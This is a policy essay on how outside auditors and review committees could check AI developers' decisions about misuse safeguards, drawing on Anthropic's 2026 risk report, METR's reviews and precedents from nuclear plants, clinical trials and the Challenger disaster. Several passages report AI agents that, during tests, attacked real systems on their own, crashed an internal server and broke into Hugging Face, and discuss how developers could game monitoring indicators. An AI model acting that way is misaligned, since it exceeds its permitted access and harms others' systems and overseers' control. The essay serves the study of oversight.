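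Anthropic dropped its commitment because competitors were not bound by anything similar, and it says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. In November, Amodei called for legislation, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". To slow AI development, Amodei would rather block the training and release of new models until they have matching safeguards than limit computing power for AI research. He suggests that Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted.

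The politics may be changing too. In February, Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Democrats have since won a majority in Congress, and their House leader had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Johnson says a backlash against AI partly defined the election.

Existing laws are a poor test of these ideas because they rely heavily on what companies write for themselves. California's SB 53, for example, leaves developers to set the acceptable level of risk in their own frameworks. Anthropic has written a separate document to satisfy SB 53, so it can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations. Mowshowitz sees the two documents as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one version for the law and another "for real".

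Legal limits can also fail. America's nuclear regulator is proposing to abandon ALARA after decades, and companies can lobby against laws. A national limit may not reach developers abroad, which is one reason Amodei wants coordination with China. But Anthropic's history cannot show how often such problems would cause a legal limit to fail, because the company could change its own policy without asking a legislature, a regulator or its competitors.

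## How an optimisation can be audited when the harm is rarely seen

Under continuing optimisation, a developer has no published limit that outsiders can hold it to, so they have to check its reasoning to judge whether it decided well. An auditor of misuse risk has no equivalent of the bank statements that a financial auditor can compare with a company's accounts, because attacks that safeguards prevent usually leave no record.

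### What an auditor can check

| Object of the audit | Typical question | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Did anyone use the model in an attack? | Almost every bad decision, because attacks are so rare |
| Estimates | Is the developer's figure for the chance of an attack reasonable? | Routes to harm that nobody included |
| Process | Did the developer run the tests and reviews it promised? | Tests that were badly designed |
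| Single decisions | Given what the developer knew, should it have refused this safeguard? | Safeguards that nobody proposed |

Outcomes are the worst basis for an audit, because a record without attacks is weak evidence that a rare risk is low. In the worked example with packages A, B and C, suppose a developer uses B and its true risk is ten times its estimate. It would have a 99.5% chance of going ten years without an attack, and an auditor who looked only at attacks would then pass it. The same auditor could also fail a careful developer that was unlucky.

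Developers' reports on the misuse they catch are the nearest thing to a record of outcomes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them biological. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a rise in blocked requests might mean more attackers, better detection or more false alarms.

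Individual cases can be ambiguous too. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a grant application that Anthropic blocked its model from helping with. The applicants wanted to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity, which could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was more suspicious because they planned to do the work at a military research institute. An auditor could count the block in the filter's favour, as a possible weapons project stopped, or against it, as a scientist turned away.

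### A log of rejected safeguards

Decisions are easier to audit than attacks because a developer makes so many of them. Suppose a developer rejected 60 safeguards last year, six of them wrongly. An auditor who examines 20 of the 60 at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one of the six. To recognise the mistake, the auditor also needs to know why the developer made the decision at the time.

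The developer should therefore keep a dated log of every safeguard it seriously considered, with the expected cost, the expected reduction in risk, the evidence for both and the name of whoever decided. The rejected safeguards matter most, because an auditor can see the ones the developer installed. In the worked example, a developer following ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 refused to move from package B to package C. Its entry might look like this:

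| Field | Entry for package C, compared with B |
|---|---|
| Extra cost | $200 million a year |
| Expected loss averted | $4 million a year |
| Cost per dollar of loss averted | $50 |
| Most the developer will pay per dollar averted | $3 |
| Decision | Refused |
| Reconsider if | Extra cost falls to $12 million, or expected loss averted rises to $67 million |

A developer can make its log look thorough by filling it with very expensive options and leaving out inconvenient ones. The auditor therefore needs other sources of options, such as competitors' practices, staff suggestions and the recommendations red teams made after breaking in. If a red team recommended a safeguard that isn't in the log, the auditor should ask why.

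The price in the fourth row has to stay the same from one decision to the next. Suppose the developer paid $8 per dollar of loss averted to protect its model from theft, which also protects its business, and then refused a biology filter that cost $2 for the same reduction in loss. It may have a good reason, but it should have to explain it. The auditor can spot this inconsistency without knowing the true level of risk, because the filter is still the better buy if both estimates are wrong by the same factor. Consistency is therefore one of the few things an auditor can test with some confidence. It doesn't show that the price is right, because that depends on how much lives and research are worth, which auditors have no special authority to decide.

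### How wrong would the estimate have to be?

The auditor next works out how large an error would reverse the decision. Package C costs $50 per dollar of loss averted, and the developer will pay up to $3, so the refusal stands unless the true benefit is at least about 17 times the estimate.

Whether an error that large is plausible depends on how the individual errors combine. In the earlier example of five uncertain quantities, independent errors kept the total within a factor of about 12, which would be too small to overturn the refusal. But if the errors all ran in the same direction, the total could be off by a factor of 243.

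It also matters whether the $4 million is a median or an average. If it is a median, the average benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the average is 2.2 times the median, or about $9 million, and Package C is still far too expensive. If the errors all go the same way, the average is 51 times the median, or just over $200 million, and C would be worth buying even without a disproportion factor. The auditor should therefore spend more time questioning the developer about whether its errors are independent than checking the exact cost of C.

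This kind of sensitivity analysis covers only the quantities in the model, so it would not reveal that the developer had forgotten an entire group of users.

### Forecasts that somebody can score

An auditor can ask the developer to predict outcomes that can be checked soon, because attacks are too rare to test the estimate of attacks directly. The developer might forecast whether an outside team will break its biology filter within 100 hours, what share of harmless virology questions the filter will refuse next quarter, or how long it will take to fix the next serious jailbreak.

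A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The second term is the penalty for being wrong. If a developer forecasts a five-in-100,000 chance of an attack and the true chance is ten times higher, the penalty is about 0.0000002, which is too small to notice. If it forecasts a 10% chance that an outside team will break a filter and the true chance is 50%, the penalty is 0.16.

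A modest number of forecasts can expose serious overconfidence. Suppose the developer gives each of 20 attempted break-ins a 10% chance of success. Five or more will succeed only about 4% of the time if that forecast is right, but 76% of the time if the true chance is 30%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so the 20 attempts can't all use the same trick.

Scoring a developer's forecasts about its filters can reveal that it doesn't understand its own safeguards, and it supplies some of the feedback that Kasirzadeh found missing. But a developer can forecast well about filters and still be bad at estimating how many people want to build a weapon, so its estimate of that number remains a guess.

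### A second estimate, and reasons to reopen the decision

The auditor should also have another team estimate the benefit of package C from the same evidence, without seeing the developer's answer, because people who have seen a figure tend to stay near it. The two estimates need not be close. If the second team puts the benefit at $20 million instead of $4 million, C still costs $10 per dollar of loss averted, and both teams would reject it. If the second team puts it at $80 million, the cost falls to $2.50 and the developer should install C. The auditor can concentrate on the second disagreement, because it changes the decision.

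A reasonable refusal may become wrong within months, so the developer should write down in advance what would make it reconsider. The log entry above has two such triggers, one for cost and one for benefit. Others might be a skilled team breaking package B in under 40 hours, a competitor running something like C at a tenth of the price, or a failure that monitoring missed for more than a week. A trigger requires the developer to make the decision again and record why, but unlike a fixed limit, it doesn't determine the answer. An auditor can check whether the developer did both on time.

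Someone outside the company should hold dated copies of the log, the forecasts and the triggers. Otherwise, the developer could quietly alter its records after an embarrassing failure to make its earlier reasoning look better.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing material that outsiders could audit. Each of its risk reports weighs risks against benefits and must record noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, corrected the company's earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk.

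From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

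Anthropic went back through the transcripts with one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

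That is probably right, but an auditor would want to know how many harmful transcripts the model failed to flag. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would not be enough to find out. If staff read 30,000 exchanges and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be one in 10,000, or about 13,000 harmful exchanges out of 133 million. A better test would be to write some harmful transcripts, hide them among the real ones and count how many the model flags.

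When Anthropic published its February 2026 report, the gap was still open and the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It rated the risk very low, and has since raised the rating to low. The error was an omission, which none of the calculations on package C would have caught. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

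The August report also shows why an auditor should keep old thresholds. Anthropic concluded that its models might give significant uplift to the kind of team that could develop new weapons, but that they did not meet the threshold it had rewritten in May. An auditor could require the developer to report results against both the old and new versions for a year after any change, so that readers can tell whether the models would have crossed the old one.

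Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed, some of it alarming, and credits the company for revealing mistakes it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the company's report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, which is a large omission for an audit of misuse.

### Indicators and how to game them

Auditors need measurements they can follow between full reviews. Each of the measurements below is useful, but a developer under pressure could make any of them look better without reducing risk.

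| Indicator | What it measures | How a developer could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours needed to break the safeguards | The work an attacker faces | Hire weaker testers, stop early, or count only tricks that unlock every answer |
| Share of harmless requests refused | The burden on legitimate users | Test with easy questions, or count evasive answers as help |
| Share of traffic that passes through the safeguards | Gaps in coverage | Leave contractors or staff out of the total |
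| Time to detect a failure | Whether monitoring works | Start the clock when an employee first reports the failure |
| Time to fix a failure | Whether the developer can respond | Block the exact wording that testers reported and close the case |

Some of these indicators are more informative in pairs. A developer can make its filter very hard to break by refusing every question about biology, but it will then refuse many more harmless requests. In a public reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that Anthropic's biological filters wrongly block so many requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He considers the filters worth these drawbacks. Published figures on how hard the filters are to break and how often they block harmless requests would let other people judge.

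The contractor gap shows why coverage belongs on the list. Testers could have spent months failing to break the classifiers while 50,000 people used the models without that protection.

Detection time depends almost entirely on when measurement starts, so an accurate log would record both how long a failure was open before the developer learned of it and how long containment took afterwards. The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but the contractors' route had already been open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two of them.

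Anthropic was also slow to notice a different kind of failure, in which its models attacked real systems on their own during tests. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, points out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Although these incidents weren't misuse, an auditor could reasonably consider them when judging a claim that Anthropic's monitoring would catch misuse quickly.

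Red-teaming results are more informative when two groups search separately. Anthropic's policy includes the goal of making its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. The company could reach that goal by improving its own team or by running a less attractive bounty, so an auditor would need to see the prize money, the number of participants and the time each group had.

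A comparison between them can also give an idea of what both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the internal team finds $n_1$ jailbreaks, the bounty hunters find $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If the internal team finds 40 jailbreaks and the bounty hunters find 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. With only five in common, the estimated total is 240, and about 175 remain. The method assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find and that the groups search independently. In practice both groups will find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low, so a high estimate is a more reliable warning than a low one is a reassurance.

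Outsiders can do little with an indicator if they don't know what the test involved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked at the biological evaluations in the documents developers publish with their models. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Readers could usually see example questions from these sets. The other evaluations can be closer to what an attacker would do, but developers gave too little information about them for readers to interpret the results.

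### What outside reviewers found

Published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have mostly concerned models acting on their own or speeding up AI research. They show how an audit of this kind works, though they are not evidence about misuse. Anthropic started with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared together with an internal review and one from METR.

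METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and several months of public use had since suggested that the model could not do the research in question.

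This audit was useful because somebody checked the raw answers, found a mistake and judged the quality of the argument separately from whether its conclusion was true. But METR could accept the conclusion only because people had kept using the model and seen what it couldn't do. For biological misuse, several months without an attack would have added very little evidence.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, besides the published text, it drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

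METR's access and freedom to publish have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarised METR's verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

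METR had much better access for the August report's section on automated research: it received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated how much AI research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

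Readers could not fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

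Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets stricter rules for outside review than the terms METR had for the August misalignment section. Reviewers in the full process see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Anthropic cannot restrict what they publish, except for confidential information.

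But a full review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, the same AI-research category that limits Anthropic's promises to delay. A model's ability to give dangerous help with biological weapons therefore doesn't trigger a review by itself, however heavily Anthropic redacts the report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review, but it had not done so for the August report, despite the correction about the contractors.

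### Pay, access and secrecy

An auditor paid by the company it audits knows that the company can usually replace it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For some randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

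The recheck would be hard to copy for misuse risk because nobody can remeasure the chance of an attack. But a regulator could recheck much of the evidence by repeating a red-team test or reading the same transcripts. Assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers would be easier still. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, by contrast, developers could pay their own evaluators.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. For an organisation that studies frontier models, that access may be worth as much as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no power that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have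 strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or whose relatives, partners or housemates work there. It also warns against choosing organisations that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The rules don't cover ordinary friendship, which is difficult to avoid in a small field, but METR's record shows that a reviewer with friends at a company can still criticise it in public. Gyges's objection about authority seems more serious, because a reviewer can't audit a company that has stopped answering.

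Secrecy is a harder problem for misuse than for research speed. A full account of why package C was or wasn't worth buying might describe the jailbreaks that beat package B and the steps of an attack where the model helps most, which nobody should publish. But most of the numbers are much less dangerous than the methods. A developer can disclose that three teams needed 30, 45 and 200 hours to break a filter without explaining how. A few reviewers with security clearance could see the rest and report, as METR does, whether their conclusions depend on something the public can't read.

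### Rules that make companies plan

An audit of this kind would mostly check how a company manages a risk, and regulators have tried that before. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules that tell companies which technology to use, rules that require a measurable result, and rules that require companies to plan how they will serve a public goal. It recommends planning rules where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure the result.

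Misuse risk clearly meets the second condition. It meets the first less well, because there are few leading developers and they use similar techniques. Regulators therefore have a reason to require some specific safeguards, such as classifiers on every route to a model, and to use planning rules for whatever those safeguards don't cover.

In one of the best-studied examples, Massachusetts has since 1989 required companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use them and assess ways of using less. A state-qualified planner must certify the resulting plan, but the company doesn't have to carry it out. This duty closely resembles keeping a log of rejected safeguards. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in states with planning laws, including Massachusetts, with plants in other states. Releases of toxic chemicals fell further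 where the laws applied, although the effect faded after about six years.

Bennear later found that some of the apparent improvement in Massachusetts came from plants that stopped reporting once their use of a chemical fell below the reporting threshold.

The result is encouraging because planning alone seems to have changed what companies did. But a factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so an honest plan could reveal changes the owners were glad to make, whereas a stricter misuse filter usually loses the developer customers. Bennear could also measure success in pounds of chemicals, but nobody could do the same study for prevented attacks. Planning rules for AI would probably work best where planning uncovers an unnoticed problem that is cheap to fix, such as a setting that switches off the logs.

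### When auditors check the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can provide comfort without much assurance. When performance is hard to observe, auditors turn to an organisation's internal controls. The organisation then learns to produce records that auditors can easily check, and both sides may start to treat good records as good performance.

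Anthropic's policy is open to this criticism. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, and the policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review can usefully establish that a report came out on time and reached the right people, but Anthropic could have passed it with no faults found during the months when the contractors had no filters.

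The contractor gap is a near-perfect example of Power's worry. Anthropic had classifiers, a policy that required them and a published report on the risk. An auditor who compared the policy with the report might have found nothing wrong, but one who typed a forbidden question into a contractor's account would have discovered the gap in minutes. Auditors of misuse safeguards should therefore spend much of their time trying to get past them, preferably unannounced and from every kind of account that can reach the model.

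The log of rejected safeguards could also become a formality. Once developers know that auditors want sensitivity analyses, their staff will produce them for every entry, even where nobody had any doubt. Scored forecasts are harder to reduce to a formality because people outside the company supply the results. The second estimate is useful for the same reason, provided the developer doesn't choose who makes it.

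### Audits in law

Governments have started to require or request audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

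What such audits achieve will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If the standard is the developer's own framework, as it is for penalties under California's SB 53, the auditor will mainly check whether the company did what it promised, and a company that promised little will find it easy to pass. Companies also change their frameworks often, as Anthropic has, so an annual auditor would have to work out which version applied on which day, often for models that customers no longer use.

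Annual audits are too slow to stop a bad release, but they could still influence the next one if the developer has to explain its past decisions. To make that possible, the law would have to require developers to record the safeguards they refuse, with their costs and expected benefits, when they refuse them. An auditor can rerun a red-team test a year later, but without that record can't recover what the developer believed when it turned down package C.

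## Whether a committee can discipline the trade-off

An audit can show that a developer applied its own price for safety consistently when it refused package C, but not that the price was right. A review committee is supposed to judge the trade-off itself, including how much weight to give the vaccine research that a stricter filter blocks. If its members have enough authority, they can change the decision before launch. Continuing optimisation depends heavily on them, because under that approach no published limit stops a developer that values its own revenue too highly.

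### The bodies that exist

OpenAI has two layers of review. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own safety leaders. The group can recommend approving a launch, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. That committee dates from May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.

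Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the safety policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, its trustees chose their own successors, held no financial stake in the company and were gaining the right to elect most of its board. A large enough majority of stockholders could change those arrangements without the trustees' consent.

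| Body | Who chooses the members | What they see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Internal evidence on capabilities and safeguards | No, they advise |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board, from its own directors | Not published in detail, but they can ask for more | Yes |
| Anthropic's board | Stockholders and the Trust | Risk reports, normally after the chief executive approves them | Under the policy, they vote only if marginal risk plays a major role |
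| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | The same reports, plus regular briefings | Same as the board |

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or whether misuse was the reason.

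The campaign doubts that the committee is equipped for the job. Its members are part-time, and the foundation has hired people to give away money but, as far as anyone can tell, nobody to help oversee the company. In September 2026 every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two recent appointees run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on the condition that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, in safety decisions. The rule is strong as written, but OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety decision.

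The advisory group's legal position is weaker still. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can be penalised for breaking this framework, but that the framework omits the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

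At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A company most needs outside judgement in this case, because it wants to proceed on the ground that its rivals are dangerous too. But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role". Presumably the chief executive and the scaling officer would decide first. They also need no vote if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026, at a time when its contractors' traffic had no biological filters.

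Since April 2026 Anthropic has let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This is useful because trustees who suspect a mistake no longer have to rely on the company's own analysis. Before the Trust gained these powers, Williams and Freund described Anthropic as "grading its own homework". But risk reports come out only every three to six months, so even a vote on one usually concerns models that people are already using.

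### A panel that saw three cases

American officials have already tried case-by-case review of research that could make a virus more dangerous. In 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, after scientists made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It allowed funding again in December 2017, under a framework known as P3CO. If an agency such as the National Institutes of Health thought a project was likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, it referred the project to a panel in the health department. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, but it had no maximum level of risk to apply.

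By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The public learned from a 2019 report in the journal *Science* that it had approved two bird flu projects. The department did not name the reviewers and would not release their reviews, saying they contained confidential details from grant applications. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity researcher, complained in the *Washington Post* that outsiders could not tell how the panel had weighed the risk of a pandemic against the knowledge the research was expected to produce.

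Three cases in five years might mean that the framework deterred risky proposals, or that such proposals never reached the panel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in January 2023 that the standard for referring a project was too vague. The health department's inspector general found that NIH had not referred a disputed grant for work on bat coronaviruses because NIH had decided that the framework did not cover it. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk has a similar weakness, since the people whose decision is in question also decide whether anyone else votes on it.

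A broader policy was due to replace P3CO on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy. The office missed that deadline. A suspension thus replaced the committee review, at least for a time, even though review was supposed to be more flexible than a ban. The panel's secrecy can't have helped, because its supporters had no public record of good decisions to defend.

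### A committee that can check its own forecasts

Radiation committees at American nuclear plants have a better record, although they have almost no independence. Their members are typically managers from operations, maintenance and radiation protection. Before a job that will expose many workers, planners add up the doses they expect each worker to receive and express the total in person-rem. If the estimate is high, the committee can send the plan back to ask for more shielding, a rehearsal or a smaller crew. After the job, it compares the estimate with the workers' measured doses.

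Suppose the committee approves a job for 40 workers at a quarter of a rem each, or 10 person-rem, and their badges record a total of 16. The managers have to explain why the dose was 60% higher than planned, and NRC inspectors may ask as well. Inspectors have treated a job as a possible planning failure when its dose exceeds 5 person-rem and is more than 50% over the plan.

The average collective dose per American reactor fell from about 790 person-rem in 1980 to less than 100 in the late 2010s. The committees were not the only cause, since plants also changed their water chemistry, replaced parts that contained cobalt and finished the extra work that regulators had ordered after the Three Mile Island accident. Still, managers who depended on the plant's income kept cutting doses for decades, by more than the NRC's dollar value for a unit of dose seemed to justify.

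This success depended on measurement. A manager can argue for a generous estimate before the job but cannot dispute the badge readings afterwards. For misuse, a committee of insiders would be most trustworthy on forecasts that can be checked against results, such as how long an outside team needs to break a filter. Its judgements about how many attackers exist could not be checked this way, so independence matters much more there.

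### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Large medical trials are a closer parallel to the committee's problem, because someone has to weigh lives against lives while the evidence is incomplete. Patients and their doctors usually don't know who is receiving the new treatment. A data monitoring board, made up of statisticians and doctors from outside the trial, reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue.

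Looking repeatedly creates a statistical trap. If the treatment does nothing and the board applies the usual 5% test at each of five looks, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Trial designers therefore set stricter boundaries in advance. Under one common scheme, devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, a board that takes five equally spaced looks considers stopping at look $k$ only if

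$$|Z_k| \geq 2.04\sqrt{5/k},$$

where $Z_k$ is the difference between the two groups measured in standard errors. The boundary is 4.56 at the first look, so almost nothing but an overwhelming result will stop the trial early. It falls to 2.04 at the last.

The boundaries guide the board without binding it. In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women, the designers made the boundaries for harm easier to cross than those for benefit. They also defined in advance a "global index", which combined heart disease, cancers, strokes, fractures and deaths, so that the board could not choose how to weight these outcomes after seeing the results. In late 1999 the board noticed more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women on the hormones, but no boundary had been crossed. It let the trial continue and had the investigators tell the participants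 about these findings. At its tenth review, in May 2002, the breast cancer results had crossed their boundary and the global index also indicated harm, so the board recommended stopping the trial about three years ahead of schedule.

This is the most encouraging precedent for combining a limit with discretion. The designers fixed the weights and the boundaries before anyone knew whom they would favour. The board then used its judgement to decide questions the designers had not settled, such as whether to warn participants about a danger that was still uncertain.

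AI developers could treat repeated looks in the same way. Suppose a model that ought to fail a safety evaluation has a 20% chance of passing by luck on each attempt. If the developer may adjust a few settings between attempts and make up to five in total, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. A committee should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand and see every result, including the failures.

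A clinical trial's monitoring board compares deaths among patients who got the treatment with deaths among those who did not, and the difference appears within a few years. A misuse committee has no control group, so its boundaries would have to apply to test results, such as the hours a skilled team needs to break a filter.

### Getting used to it

A standing committee sees the same kind of problem again and again, and may come to find it normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed on a cold morning, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had found unexpected damage to such seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and presented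 that conclusion at a formal review before the next launch. Damage that had once been a warning became an accepted risk, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules before the Challenger disaster, contrary to the usual explanation that they broke them under pressure to launch. The reviews took place and people documented their reasoning, which casts doubt on the expectation that a review committee will prevent a slide in standards.

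Fixed limits also give little protection against habit when the same person can impose and waive them. In July 1985, after worse damage to the seals, the booster project's manager placed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight.

Suppose a committee starts with a hypothetical limit of 20 expected deaths a year and accepts anything up to 10% above what it accepted last time. After eight decisions it could be accepting 43 without ever having approved a large change. If it had compared each proposal with the original 20, it would have noticed the drift by the second or third. Sometimes the original limit was too strict, and experience is a good reason to move it. The committee can distinguish a justified change from drift by writing down, before the limit is next exceeded, what evidence would justify relaxing it. A year without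 an attack should not count as such evidence.

Something like Vaughan's pattern appeared at OpenAI in 2026, though it concerned the containment of models that acted on their own rather than misuse. According to Not For Private Gain, responders linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server a week later. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations within three days, shortly before the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while". Nobody has disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about any of these incidents.

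### What a committee would need

A committee's independence depends on where its members get their information as well as on who appoints them. If five people each have a 70% chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all five rely on one briefing from the company and share its mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. A committee therefore needs staff who can run or commission their own tests, which makes the lack of known staff at OpenAI's foundation a more serious defect than the members' other jobs.

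Who appoints the committee matters most when it has to contradict the company in public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. Within a day, the trial's monitoring board, which a government agency had convened, objected that the company might have used outdated figures. The agency published the objection, and AstraZeneca issued a revised figure of 76%. A board that the company had picked might have raised the matter only in private, or not at all.

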